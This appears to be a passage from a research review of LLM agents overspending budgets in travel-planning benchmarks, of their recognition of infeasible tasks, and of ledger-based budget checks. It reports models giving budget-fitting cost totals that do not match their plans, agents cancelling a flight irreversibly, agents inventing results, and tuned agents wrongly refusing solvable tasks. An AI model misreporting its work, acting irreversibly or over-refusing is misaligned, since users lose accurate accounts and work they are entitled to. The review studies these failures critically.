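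Gamage concludes that the mechanism is diluted attention, but the experiment measured the models' answers, not their internal attention. Other recent work also relies on this explanation without testing it. *StateGate* (2026), which presents a method for controlling long agent runs, assumes that an agent's chance of acting on a statement never rises as the prompt grows and eventually approaches zero. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) cites earlier findings that models recall material in the middle of long inputs less well and follow instructions less reliably as inputs lengthen. Its system keeps the safety constraint outside the prompt.

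If agents break constraints mainly because they lose track of them, repeating the constraints should solve most of the problem. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried this with household tasks such as removing wrinkles from a suit. The agent proposes a plan and learns of a hidden constraint, such as having no iron in the house, only when the plan breaks it. It must then revise the plan to satisfy every constraint it has learned so far. Ten models repeatedly broke constraints they already knew about, on average about 0.8 times per task.

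Liu and colleagues then gave four models a list of all known constraints at every turn. The share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying all the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But accuracy, which also requires the plan to be effective, safe and physically plausible, rose by less than three points for three of the four models. The reminders therefore helped the models obey the constraints but did little to help them find good plans within those constraints. None of the constraints was a budget, and reminders about a budget could have different effects.

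Misreading the request is unlikely to explain overspending on TravelPlanner. In *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to list the constraints in the benchmark's requests. The models were right 99.9% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. They were far worse at applying the constraints. Given lists of accommodation and a request with a room type or a house rule, they picked exactly the right set of options in only 9% and 10% of cases.

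Stating the constraints separately, in addition to the request, raised these figures to 18% and 24%. Making a constraint more prominent therefore helps even without a long history of tool calls, but most of the errors remain. Without the separate list, both models also missed more than 70% of the suitable accommodation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues left prices out of this test, but an agent that overlooks most of the suitable hotels can easily overlook the cheapest one, and then spend more than necessary while following every rule it was given.

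These results make it plausible that long prompts contribute to overspending, but they don't show how much. A direct test would keep the trip and its prices the same, vary the number of search results shown before the hotel choice, and count how often the agent picks the expensive hotel.

### Accounting errors

An agent can remember the limit and still overspend because its figures are wrong. Group size is easy to miss. TravelPlanner multiplies the price of each meal by the number of travellers, so four people who each spend $60 a day on meals for five days spend $1,200. An agent that forgets the group size records $300.

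Wrong units can also cause overspending. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs, 685 of them from TravelPlanner, in which people marked the earliest step with a decisive, unrepaired error. In one of the travel runs, the agent responsible for accommodation treated nightly prices as totals for two nights. The lodging cost stayed at half its real value through further planning and several budget checks, even though a later step corrected a separate arithmetic error in the budget for food and activities.

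The same mistake would hide the problem in the three-day trip. If the agent takes $220 as the price for both nights, it calculates $300 + $220 + $120 + $260 = $900 and concludes that $100 is left. Adding the numbers again gives the same total, so the agent can find the mistake only by checking the hotel record to see what the price covers. Even a correct test for dead ends would fail, because S is $220 too low.

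Such errors can occur long before a run ends. Across the whole collection, a median of 48 recorded steps followed the step the annotators marked, though not all of those steps necessarily used the wrong figure. Their origin is also hard to identify afterwards. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time. The best automatic method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested found the marked step in 24% of all runs and 19% of the TravelPlanner runs.

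Models sometimes report totals that do not reflect the items in their plans. In one case from *TravelEval*, a model reported a cost of 2,930 yuan against a limit of 3,000, but the listed items added up to 5,420, including 4,000 for flights between cities. In another case, a model left out days four to six of a seven-day trip and still reported a total of exactly 4,200 yuan, the same as the budget. Because both totals are at or near the limit, the models may have written down a figure that fitted the budget instead of adding up the costs, though two cases are too few to tell.

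The second case came from a version of the agent that had to reason step by step before answering. The extra reasoning did not improve its accounting in this instance. When the model answered directly, it produced a complete plan for 4,130 yuan.

Omitted items can also make an unaffordable plan look cheaper than it is. In the Tennessee run, the lodging for the first two days had room for only two of the four travellers. Booking space for the other two could have raised the bill above $9,358.90.

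Accounting errors don't always lead to overspending. An agent that overstates prices, as one did in DeepPlanning, may reject a trip that the user could afford.

Sometimes the agent copies a price correctly but the database is wrong. Bui and colleagues found 347 accommodation records in TravelPlanner priced below $10 a night, including 142 priced at $0. An agent looking for the cheapest room will tend to choose these records. Such a room helps the plan pass the benchmark's budget check, because the evaluation uses the same prices, but a real traveller would find out the true price when booking.

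### Limits that arrive or change during the conversation

Users often mention a budget after planning has started. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested how this timing affects whether a model stays within the budget. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were given 120 TravelPlanner requests, with either all the constraints at once or some of them in later messages. The constraints covered budget, cuisine, room type and house rules. The models didn't use tools, because each request came with the necessary travel information. They had to produce a complete plan after each message. The table gives the share of final plans that were within budget.

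| When the model learned the budget | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Together with everything else | 52% | 44% |
| In the first of two messages | 47% | 45% |
| In the last of two messages | 63% | 67% |
| In the second of three messages | 54% | 52% |
| In the last of three messages | 62% | 56% |

Both models kept to the budget most often when it was the last instruction they received. They may give more weight to recent instructions, or they may benefit from already having a complete plan in which to look for cheaper options. There is also no later request to disturb the plan. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

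Oh and colleagues also found that after the user's final change, which added a requirement such as a room type, between 13% and 25% of plans went from within budget to over budget, depending on the model and the number of messages. Only 4% to 11% went from over budget to within budget. The models apparently addressed the new requirement without rechecking the trip's total cost.

*AdaPlanBench* found something similar outside travel. Liu and colleagues gave models feedback on the quality of their failed plans and let them revise. Accuracy rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied all the constraints fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models focused on the newest criticism and broke constraints they had previously satisfied.

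Agents can exceed a budget to satisfy even a mild preference. In 134 further scenarios, Oh and colleagues stated a budget and then added a preference, such as eating at a certain type of restaurant several times "if possible". They set the budget too low to satisfy the preference, so the agent should have given it up. GPT-4o exceeded the budget to satisfy the preference in 59% of cases, and Llama did so in 62%.

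When these models received all the constraints in one message and made no tool calls, about half of their plans still exceeded the budget, even though the instructions specified that all prices were per person and per night. Overspending therefore does not require a long history of tool results that crowds out the budget limit, though the reference data may have made the prompt long anyway.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 keep to budgets much better. These tests can't show whether the order of the constraints still matters for the newer models.

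The order of the constraints matters less for whether the whole plan is valid. Bui and colleagues report final pass rates on three-message versions of the same benchmark, where the later constraints included either the budget or the number of travellers. HiMAP-Travel passed 37.5% of requests when this constraint came last and 37.3% when it came before a local one. An ordinary tool-using agent running on GPT-4 did slightly better when the constraint came earlier, at 17.2% against 15.3%. Giving the budget late may therefore help an agent stay within it without producing more plans that meet every constraint.

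Oh and colleagues only added constraints, and never changed existing ones, so that every request would remain solvable. A change can make a sound plan unworkable. Suppose the traveller in the three-day trip starts with a limit of $1,200. The $220 hotel is a valid choice because it brings the whole trip to $1,120. If the traveller lowers the limit to $1,000 after the agent has booked the hotel, S + R is still $1,120 but now exceeds B. The agent has made no mistake, yet it must cancel the hotel or fail. Adding a traveller would have a similar effect by raising R while B stays the same.

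### Causes in a sample of failed plans

Bui and colleagues examined 200 of HiMAP-Travel's failed test plans by hand. Overspending was the most common failure (68 plans, or 34%), ahead of repeated restaurants and attractions (23.5%). In 42 of the 68 plans that overspent (62%), the agents spent too much on the first two days and left too little for the rest. In the other 26 (38%), small errors in tracking the budget accumulated.

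Early choices therefore seem to cause more overspending than accounting errors do, at least in this system. But the groups are based on where the money went, so they don't explain why the agent spent it. The first group would include both an agent that ignored the limit on day one and one that remembered the limit but didn't reserve money for later. If annotators often disagree about where a run went wrong, as they did in *LongRCA Bench*, the 62% to 38% split is only approximate. HiMAP-Travel also has safeguards that a simple agent lacks, so its remaining failures may not be typical.

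The paper gives the number of failed test plans as 473 in one place and 637 in another. A final pass rate of 52.65% on 1,000 requests implies about 473. The discrepancy makes little difference to the share of failures caused by overspending, which is 31.6% in an automatic classification of the 637 and 34% in the sample.

The system's overspending rate is harder to determine. The paper gives it as 4.1%, but if overspending caused 34% of 473 failures, about 16% of all plans would have gone over budget. The sample is more useful for comparing causes than for estimating that rate.

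Most of these overruns were probably much smaller than the one in the Tennessee run. In the automatic classification, the plans that failed on budget cost an average of 107.4% of the money available, which is $74 too much on a $1,000 budget.

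## Whether agents recognise that a task can no longer be finished

In the three-day trip, an agent that recognised the dead end as soon as it booked the $220 hotel could change the hotel, or at least stop. To do so, it needs a realistic estimate of what the rest of the trip will cost. BAGEN (Lin et al.) tests whether language models can make such estimates about their own runs. Most of its tests concern tokens, but one concerns money. Other researchers have given agents requests that no plan can satisfy and counted how often the agents decline.

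### How BAGEN tests cost estimates

The agent first attempts a task with no cap on its budget, while software logs each turn, the resources it uses and the final outcome. For every turn except the last, Lin and colleagues then show the same model the run up to that point and a summary of what it has used so far. They ask how much more it will need to finish within a stated limit. The model answers with a range or with the word "impossible". The correct answer comes from the rest of the log, which the model can't see.

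A run of ten turns gives nine predictions. Lin and colleagues did not ask for estimates during the original run because answering also uses tokens, which would have been mixed with the tokens used for the task.

An answer of "impossible" counts as correct here if the recorded run failed or exceeded the limit, even if different actions would have succeeded. The test therefore measures whether a model can predict its own failure, not whether it can tell that a task has no solution.

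Lin and colleagues score the ranges only on runs that succeeded. If the run went on to use r more tokens and the model predicted between l and h, the score is

1 − (h − l)/r if l ≤ r ≤ h, and 0 otherwise,

with a minimum of 0. Suppose that a run has used 1,500 tokens and finishes after another 800. A prediction of 700 to 900 contains the true figure and is 200 tokens wide, so it scores 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. A prediction of 400 to 1,200 also contains it but scores 0, because the range is as wide as the remaining cost. A prediction of 500 to 700 scores 0 because it misses, and so does "impossible". The scoring gets stricter towards the end of a run. With 100 tokens left, even a correct range scores 0 if it is 100 tokens wide.

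### The four environments

Token use is measured in three environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on an 8×8 grid, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. It can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable while most of the tokens remain. In Search-R1, the agent answers questions that take several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it fixes reported bugs in real software projects and can take up to 160 turns.

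The fourth environment, Warehouse, is closer to financial planning. The agent manages a consumer-electronics distributor that orders from factories and supplies five retailers, with demand taken from 22 weeks of real sales data. It starts with $500,000 in cash, no stock and space for 50,000 items, and makes decisions every two weeks. Factories need 25 to 45 days to make the goods, shipping then takes about 32 days by sea or 6 by air, and retailers pay 30 days after a sale. An order therefore uses up cash and storage space long before it earns anything. The agent has limits on spending, time and storage, with the storage limit measured in item-weeks (one item stored for one week).

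Warehouse has no natural definition of success, since more cash is always better. Lin and colleagues created one after the runs had finished by pairing each run with a target for final cash and a set of limits. They chose values that the run had met for half the runs, and for the other half drew values at random until they found some that the run had not met. The agent wasn't working towards these values during the run, so a "failing" run may be a sensible one paired with an unreachable target.

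Lin and colleagues ran each of five models 128 times in each environment except SWE-bench, where they ran each 64 times. They turned reasoning off or set it to low. More reasoning, or a newer model, might give better estimates.

### Optimism and late recognition

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, when an agent's estimated range missed the true remaining cost, it was more often too low than too high. Weaker models underestimated more than stronger ones. An agent that underestimates the remaining cost will fail to recognise some tasks that can no longer be finished within budget.

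The models also recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Seeing more of a run did not reliably improve models' judgments of whether a task could be finished. Lin and colleagues compared judgments at the first turn with those across all turns, using a score that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. Across all turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.9 points higher on Sokoban than at the first turn, while Qwen3-235B scored 12.5 points lower on SWE-bench.

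For Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a simple calculation, which assumed that the remaining turns would use as much storage and money on average as the turns so far. The models usually predicted storage use better, especially early in the run, but the calculation was often just as good at predicting spending.

Models that succeeded at more tasks did not reliably give better estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8%), but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true cost, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation quality, but this is based on at most 15 combinations of model and environment, because Warehouse has no success rate. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

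### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues used the recorded runs to calculate the effect of a fail-fast rule in which software ends a run the first time the model answers "impossible". They report that the rule would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failing runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for each model, with all environments combined.

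| Model | Tokens saved on failing runs | Failing runs stopped | False alarms per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The savings are larger than the late recognition would suggest because the rule stops a run after a single "impossible" prediction. If a model had a 75% chance of judging a failing run feasible at each prediction, and its predictions were independent, it would have a 94% chance of answering "impossible" at least once in ten predictions.

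By the same arithmetic, the share of successful runs stopped by mistake can be higher than the rate in the last column, because that rate is per prediction and a single false alarm ends the whole run. If each successful run has ten predictions and the model raises a false alarm on 5% of them, the rule would stop 40% of those runs if the alarms are independent. It would stop as few as 5% if the alarms all occurred in the same few runs, and 50% if no run had more than one.

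Almost all the false alarms came from Warehouse, as did the largest savings.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failing runs (range across models) | False alarms (all models) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

GPT-5.2 Instant raised 176 false alarms in Warehouse, where each run has ten predictions, so the alarms came from at least 18 runs. Only 64 of the model's Warehouse runs met their targets, so the rule would have stopped at least 28% of those successful runs. The published false-alarm rate is 13.8%, partly because its denominator of 1,279 predictions appears to include those made on failing runs. Lin and colleagues don't show how they calculated the overall loss of 1.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss clearly differs a lot between environments.

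In the other three environments, the models raised 17 false alarms in about 7,000 predictions. Stopping early did almost no harm there, but it also saved less. The SWE-bench result is slightly less certain than it looks, because Lin and colleagues tested at most 512 points per model instead of every turn.

Stopping runs early cannot by itself raise the success rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs would succeed, and that the detector stops 25 of the 40 failing runs and 3 of the successful ones. The agent uses fewer tokens, but only 57 runs succeed. Even a perfect detector would leave the number at 60. To get above 60, the agent has to put the saved tokens to use, such as by making a new attempt.

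The token savings also exclude the tokens used to make the predictions. For each prediction, the model must read the run so far and write an answer, in successful runs as well as failing ones. The net saving would therefore be smaller, and could disappear if most runs succeed.

### Training a model to recognise failure

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 794 examples from an easier version of Sokoban with a single box. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. After this step, Qwen's accuracy at judging whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%.

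Half the test cases were impossible, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%. The untrained model scored below that. Lin and colleagues conclude that it could already recognise impossible cases and only needed to learn the answer format. But the training examples could instead have taught it to recognise impossible positions in this puzzle.

The amount of training changed the balance between missing impossible tasks and misjudging finishable ones as impossible. In one series, after two passes through the training data, the model correctly classified all the finishable cases and 75% of the impossible ones. After five passes, it correctly classified 94% of the finishable cases and 87% of the impossible ones. If used to decide when to stop, the later version would end more hopeless runs but also more runs that could have been finished.

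The model's predicted ranges for token use improved less. Before training, they contained the true value 10.5% of the time. After the supervised training, Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward narrow ranges that contained the true value. This raised the figure to 47%, with the middle of the range typically off by 28%. Other versions produced ranges that contained the true value up to 97% of the time, but these could be 2,000 tokens wide, which is of little use when the limit is 2,500.

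Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage failed in all three attempts. In two, the model answered "impossible" every time, so a stopping rule based on its answers would have ended every run at the first turn. In the third, it gave single numbers instead of ranges.

The training also transferred poorly. Three models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 and tested on the other earned only 17% to 36% as much reward as on their original task. They judged feasibility correctly in 41% to 50% of cases, compared with 84.6% for a model trained and tested on Warehouse. The format was much the same in Sokoban and Search-R1, so the training seems to have taught more than a format. An agent for travel planning would therefore probably need training examples from travel planning.

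### Requests that no plan can satisfy

If a three-day trip can't be done for $900, a human travel agent would normally say so. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) found that human agents questioned infeasible requests and proposed alternatives, while AI tools rarely did. Travellers who used AI tools often discovered the problem only after receiving a plan.

Benchmark results are better, at least for strong models. Qi and colleagues tested 15 models on TREK's 267 infeasible trips and found that the share correctly refused ranged from 23.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B to 97.0% for GPT-5.6, with a median of 84.3%. A model could refuse well without planning well. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly refused 91.0% of the infeasible trips but produced a fully correct plan for only 4.9% of the feasible ones.

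These refusal rates don't separate out the trips whose budget is too low. A budget that is too low may be harder to recognise than a missing hotel, because no single search reveals the problem.

An agent could also get a high refusal rate by refusing too often. GPT-5.6 included everything the user explicitly requested on at least 86.7% of the solvable trips, so it refused at most 13.3% of them.

### Missing tools and contradictory instructions

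Agents fail to recognise impossible tasks more often in some other settings. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools. They ran each original task with several models, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked 283 of the altered tasks and judged 94.7% impossible. The researchers instructed the models to assess feasibility first and to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing.

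Single agents nevertheless went ahead on 23.5% of these tasks with GPT-5.5 and on 73.9% with Qwen3.5-9B, the best and worst of the nine models in the main comparison. Going ahead used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. Cheng and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which a model reached the right answer despite the missing tool. In 91 of them, the model called none of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorised public test data.

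It is unclear how many, if any, of the runs that wrongly went ahead without the necessary tool failed, because the published counts of those that reached the right answer are the same as the counts of all such runs.

When one model wrote a plan and another carried it out, the pair went ahead on only 2.6% to 19.6% of the impossible tasks, far less often than single models did. The planner has to list the tools it needs before using any, which may reveal earlier that one is missing. But Cheng and colleagues did not run these pairs on the solvable tasks, so the improvement could also come from the pairs stopping more often on all tasks.

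How often models refuse an impossible task depends heavily on why it is impossible. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, asked 12 models to write plans for 400 unsolvable tasks. Refusal rates across models ranged from 60% to 80% when the constraints contradicted each other, from 6% to 65% when information was missing, and from 2% to 75% when a necessary tool was missing.

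Contradictions were much harder to recognise in tests where agents could act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act on one and decline the other. The reasons to decline include contradictory constraints, missing information, failed tools and serious risks. Overall, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should act on and declined 59.1% of those they should decline. For contradictory constraints, these figures were 90% and 41%. A budget that is too low also contradicts the task's other requirements, but an agent can discover this only after looking up prices, so it may be even harder to recognise.

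### Recognising a problem and acting on it

Agents often see evidence that they should stop and continue anyway. In some AgentAbstain tasks, the reason to decline appears only during the run. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to decline these tasks, they had already seen the evidence in a tool result. Liu and colleagues also describe a task in which seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. An agent that recognises the problem only after an irreversible step leaves the user worse off than if it had refused immediately.

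Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured recognition and action separately. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 64 impossible or ambiguous tasks in a computer terminal, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84%), but it also stopped in the required way, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (41%). Measuring only whether the model sees a problem would therefore overestimate how often the agent stops.

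Agents had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared partway through a run. Chen and colleagues automatically tuned an agent's harness, including its prompts and stopping behaviour. Even then, the agent stopped properly on only 44% of terminal tasks and 24% of retail tasks with a hidden obstacle, compared with at least 65% when the obstacle was visible earlier. It never stopped properly on 11 hidden-obstacle retail tasks that were not used in the tuning. A budget dead end also appears partway through a run, but none of these tests isolates it.

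### Wrongly declining solvable tasks

Agents currently seem to give up on tasks they could still finish much less often than they fail to recognise that a task can no longer be finished. Sun and colleagues included 300 cases in which a tool had failed but a substitute was available. None of the 12 models refused more than 2% of these cases, and most models switched to the substitute in the majority of them.

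Efforts to make agents stop can increase wrong refusals. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of their harness adjustment, one that rewarded only correct stopping and one that also rewarded finishing solvable tasks. On new, solvable terminal tasks, agents wrongly declined 4.4% with the first version and 0.7% with the second.

The adjustment that rewarded only stopping did more harm on the retail tasks. After it, the agent solved 9 of 32 new solvable tasks, down from 19, and still stopped correctly on only 8 of 32 new impossible ones. After the adjustment that rewarded both outcomes, the agent still solved 19 of the solvable tasks, wrongly refused none, and stopped correctly on 10 of the impossible ones. Each figure comes from a single attempt per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance, but the fall from 19 to 9 is large enough to be a concern.

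## Checking each purchase before it is committed

Language models often detect too late that they can't finish a plan within its budget, so some systems move the budget check into ordinary software. The software keeps a ledger of committed spending and checks each purchase against the limit before recording it. The model can still select poor purchases, but it no longer has to keep track of the limit or add up the total.

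### How a ledger works

The agent proposes an item, and the software does the rest:

1. It looks up the price and multiplies it by the number of nights or travellers.
2. It adds the result to the spending so far and compares the sum with the limit.
3. If the sum is within the limit, it records the purchase and the new total.
4. If not, it leaves the total unchanged and returns a typed error, a short code such as "budget exceeded" that identifies the kind of violation.

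Bui and colleagues describe such a ledger for HiMAP-Travel. It stores total spending, the restaurants and attractions already chosen, and the means of transport between cities. The software has four operations. "Check" tests a proposal without changing anything. "Commit" tests the proposal and records it if it passes. "Checkpoint" saves the ledger's current state, and "rollback" restores it.

HiMAP-Travel commits a whole day's purchases together. In one published run, a traveller with $1,700 wants to go from St. Petersburg to Rockford, Illinois, for three days. The agent planning day one finds a $474 flight and a $210 room, and skips meals and attractions to save money. A costing tool calculates that the day costs $684, leaving $1,016 for the other two days. The agent then declares the day finished, which triggers the check and the commit.

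Up to three day planners work at the same time, so two of them could try to spend the same money. Suppose day one of the $1,000 trip has cost $560, which leaves $440, and the planners for days two and three propose spending $260 and $300. If both read the $440 balance before either commits, both purchases pass the test and the trip costs $1,120. A lock prevents this by letting only one planner use the ledger at a time. The software holds the lock from the test until it has recorded the new total. If day two's planner goes first, day three's $300 purchase is tested against the remaining $180 and fails. Planners waited an average of 12 milliseconds for the lock, while a seven-day itinerary took 72 seconds.

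The lock keeps the total within the limit but doesn't help the last planner find something affordable. If all three planners start with the $220 hotel, the last one to commit fails whatever the order. The day-three planner has no hotel night to change. The day-one or day-two planner could switch to the $120 hotel, but the trip would still exceed the limit at $1,020. To complete the trip within the limit, the system has to undo an earlier choice.

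HiMAP-Travel's rollback depends on free cancellation, which travellers often get with a hotel hold or an unticketed flight reservation. Bui and colleagues tested it only in a simulation where every action is reversible. After a non-refundable purchase, the software could restore the ledger's old total, but the traveller wouldn't get the money back.

### Running-total and lookahead checks

HiMAP-Travel's ledger uses a running-total check. If the agent has spent S and proposes an item that costs c, the software accepts the item when

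S + c ≤ B.

A lookahead check also counts R′, the remaining minimum cost after this purchase:

S + c + R′ ≤ B.

The table applies both to the $1,000 trip with the expensive hotel.

| Proposed purchase | S + c | Running-total check | S + c + R′ | Lookahead check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight, $300 | $300 | Accepts | $920 | Accepts |
| Two nights at $220, $440 | $740 | Accepts | $1,120 | Rejects |
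| Three days of meals, $120 | $860 | Accepts | Not reached | |
| Return flight, $260 | $1,120 | Rejects | Not reached | |

The running-total check doesn't detect the problem until the agent has $140 left and needs a $260 flight. The lookahead check rejects the hotel immediately, and its error message can include the most the agent can spend on the two nights, which is B − S − R′ = $1,000 − $300 − $380 = $320. The cheaper hotel, at $240, is within this limit.

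If R′ is a true lower bound, the lookahead check never rejects a purchase that could be part of an affordable plan. Suppose the agent could finish the trip after the purchase by spending C more, with S + c + C ≤ B. Since R′ can't exceed C, S + c + R′ is also at most B, and the purchase passes.

The guarantee fails if R′ is too high. An agent that had found only a $400 return flight would set R′ at $520 after choosing a hotel. The check would then reject even the $120 hotel, because $300 + $240 + $520 = $1,060. Setting R′ to zero is safe if no later purchase can reduce the total, and it turns the lookahead check into the running-total check.

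Discounts can make even the running-total check fail. Suppose a shop takes $50 off baskets of $300 or more and the shopper has $280. A basket with a list price of $290 is too expensive, but adding a $15 item brings the price down to $255. A check on list prices would reject the basket before the agent could qualify for the discount. The coupon tasks in DeepPlanning can create the same problem.

A true lower bound can also be too low, in which case the check may miss a dead end. The easiest way to calculate R′ is to add up the lowest price of each missing item, but the cheapest items may not go together. Suppose a $260 flight home leaves before the buses run, so the traveller needs a $90 taxi to the airport. A later flight costs $340, with a $10 bus ride. Getting home costs $350 either way, but adding the cheapest flight to the cheapest ride gives $270. The check would let the agent overspend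 by up to $80 earlier in the trip.

### Forward checking

The lookahead check resembles forward checking, a search method that Haralick and Elliott describe in *Increasing Tree Search Efficiency for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1980). In a constraint satisfaction problem, a program must choose a value for each of several variables so that no two choices conflict. One example is placing six queens on a 6×6 chessboard, one in each row, so that none attacks another.

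Ordinary backtracking tests each new queen only against those already on the board. Forward checking also crosses out the squares that the new queen attacks in every empty row. If a row has no squares left, the program immediately tries another position for the new queen.

Forward checking doesn't compare the later rows with each other, so it misses some dead ends. With queens in columns A, C and E of the first three rows, row four's only free square is in column B and row six's is in column D. Queens on those two squares would attack each other, but each remaining row still has a free square, so the program continues and finds the problem only after filling row four. Similarly, the cheap flight and the cheap bus ride are each available, but the traveller can't use both.

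More thorough methods do compare the later rows. Forward checking still performed better in all of Haralick and Elliott's tests, because the extra comparisons found too few conflicts to make up for the computation they required. This suggests that a quick estimate of R′ might work well for an agent, even if the estimate misses some dead ends. The comparison is loose, however, because each of their constraints involves two variables, while a budget involves every purchase. No two purchases in the $1,120 trip total more than $1,000, so checking pairs would not reveal that the trip is over budget.

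Haralick and Elliott also recommend starting where failure is most likely, such as the row with the fewest free squares. This works for budgets too. The flights and meals in the $1,000 trip have only one price each and come to $680. If the agent commits them first, it has $320 left, and even the running-total check rejects the $440 hotel at once.

### HiMAP-Travel without its ledger

Bui and colleagues ran HiMAP-Travel with and without the ledger on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests.

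| | With the ledger | Without the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Final pass rate | 52.78% | 43.2% or 41.2% |
| Over budget | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| Repeated a restaurant | 7.7% | 34.1% |
| Repeated an attraction | 9.9% | 28.7% |
| Average time | 72 s | 65 s |

The ledger seems to add 10 to 12 percentage points to the final pass rate and to take about seven more seconds per plan. The gain is a range because two tables in the paper list different pass rates for the version without the ledger. The ledger helps most on the hardest third of requests, where removing it lowers the pass rate from 36.8% to 18.4%. The full system's over-budget rate is 4.8% in one of the two tables.

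The experiment removed all the ledger's rules at once, so it doesn't show how much the budget check contributes. Bui and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to repeated venues. Planners working in parallel tend to choose the same popular places, and 82% of the duplicates involved venues rated at least 4.5 stars. But overspending also rose by about eight points, which could account for a good part of the loss. The duplicate rates are hard to compare with the pass rates because the paper describes the duplicate rates as shares of failed plans in one place but seems to treat them as shares of all plans elsewhere.

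An agent that plans one day at a time would probably gain less from such a ledger, because its earlier restaurant choices are already in its prompt. Bui and colleagues report that the sequential agent repeated restaurants in only 5.8% of plans. Much of the ledger's benefit in HiMAP-Travel may therefore come from solving a problem that parallel planning creates.

### Why some plans still exceed the limit

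Bui and colleagues argue that the ledger's total can never exceed the budget, whatever order the planners commit purchases in. The argument is sound, yet the full system still returns some plans that are over budget. The paper reports a rate of 4.1%, but the true rate may be much higher, because another table shows only 71.2% of validation plans passing the budget check.

Some of the other 28.8% may have failed for a reason other than budget. TravelPlanner's evaluator automatically fails a plan on the user's requirements if information is missing or an item isn't in the database. But at most about 14% of the plans had either problem, which would leave roughly 15% over budget. On the test set of 1,000 requests, 201 plans were automatically classified as over budget.

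The most likely explanation is that the guarantee covers the ledger but not the returned plan. HiMAP-Travel makes up to three attempts at a trip. If all three fail, it rolls back the ledger but still returns the attempt with the highest score. The score penalizes overspending, but an over-budget plan can still score highest. Test plans that failed on budget took an average of 2.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 for all failed plans, which supports this explanation. Returning failed attempts could also help explain why 28.4% of plans went over budget in the version with a ledger but no coordinator.

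This can't be the whole explanation if the paper's figures are right. Only four of the 180 validation requests (2.2%) had no accepted plan after three attempts, which is fewer than the lowest reported number of over-budget plans. The ledger and the evaluator may also use different prices, because the ledger adds up the costs of the items that agents propose, while the evaluator looks up each item again by approximate name and could find a different record.

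Software could enforce the limit by returning only plans that pass the ledger check. Travellers would then get an error instead of an unaffordable itinerary, but the number of valid plans would stay the same.

### Rules that the ledger doesn't cover

A ledger enforces only the rules written into it. HiMAP-Travel's ledger does not check room types, cuisine or minimum stays, among other things. In one case, the system planned a five-day trip for $1,642, within the $1,900 budget, but the plan failed because it included one night in a Charlotte room with a two-night minimum. Bui and colleagues propose adding the number of nights left in each city to the ledger, so that the software can reject such a room when the agent picks it.

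Even a simple rule, such as a ban on repeating a restaurant, can be hard to encode, because the software has to recognise different spellings of the same name. When Bui and colleagues required an exact match, the ledger missed 12 duplicates. A similarity threshold of 0.85 made it wrongly block eight bookings, so they settled on 0.95.

The budget rule is easier to encode but depends on correct prices. If the database lists a room at $0, as TravelPlanner's sometimes does, the ledger adds nothing to the total, and a lookahead check could also use $0 as its estimate of the cheapest night.

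### Checks judged by a language model

A language model can check constraints that nobody has coded. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out a written plan one step at a time. At the start, a model lists the constraints that the task implies, each with a single condition. After a step, it picks out the relevant ones. One model call then reasons about whether the step breaks any of them, and a second call uses that reasoning to give a verdict. The calls are separate because when a single answer contained both, the verdict sometimes contradicted the reasoning.

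The checking model receives a summary of the work so far, the latest step and the constraint, but not the original task. Srivastava and colleagues found that the model might try to solve the task instead of checking the step if the prompt included the full task. If the step fails the check, the system tries again with an explanation of the error.

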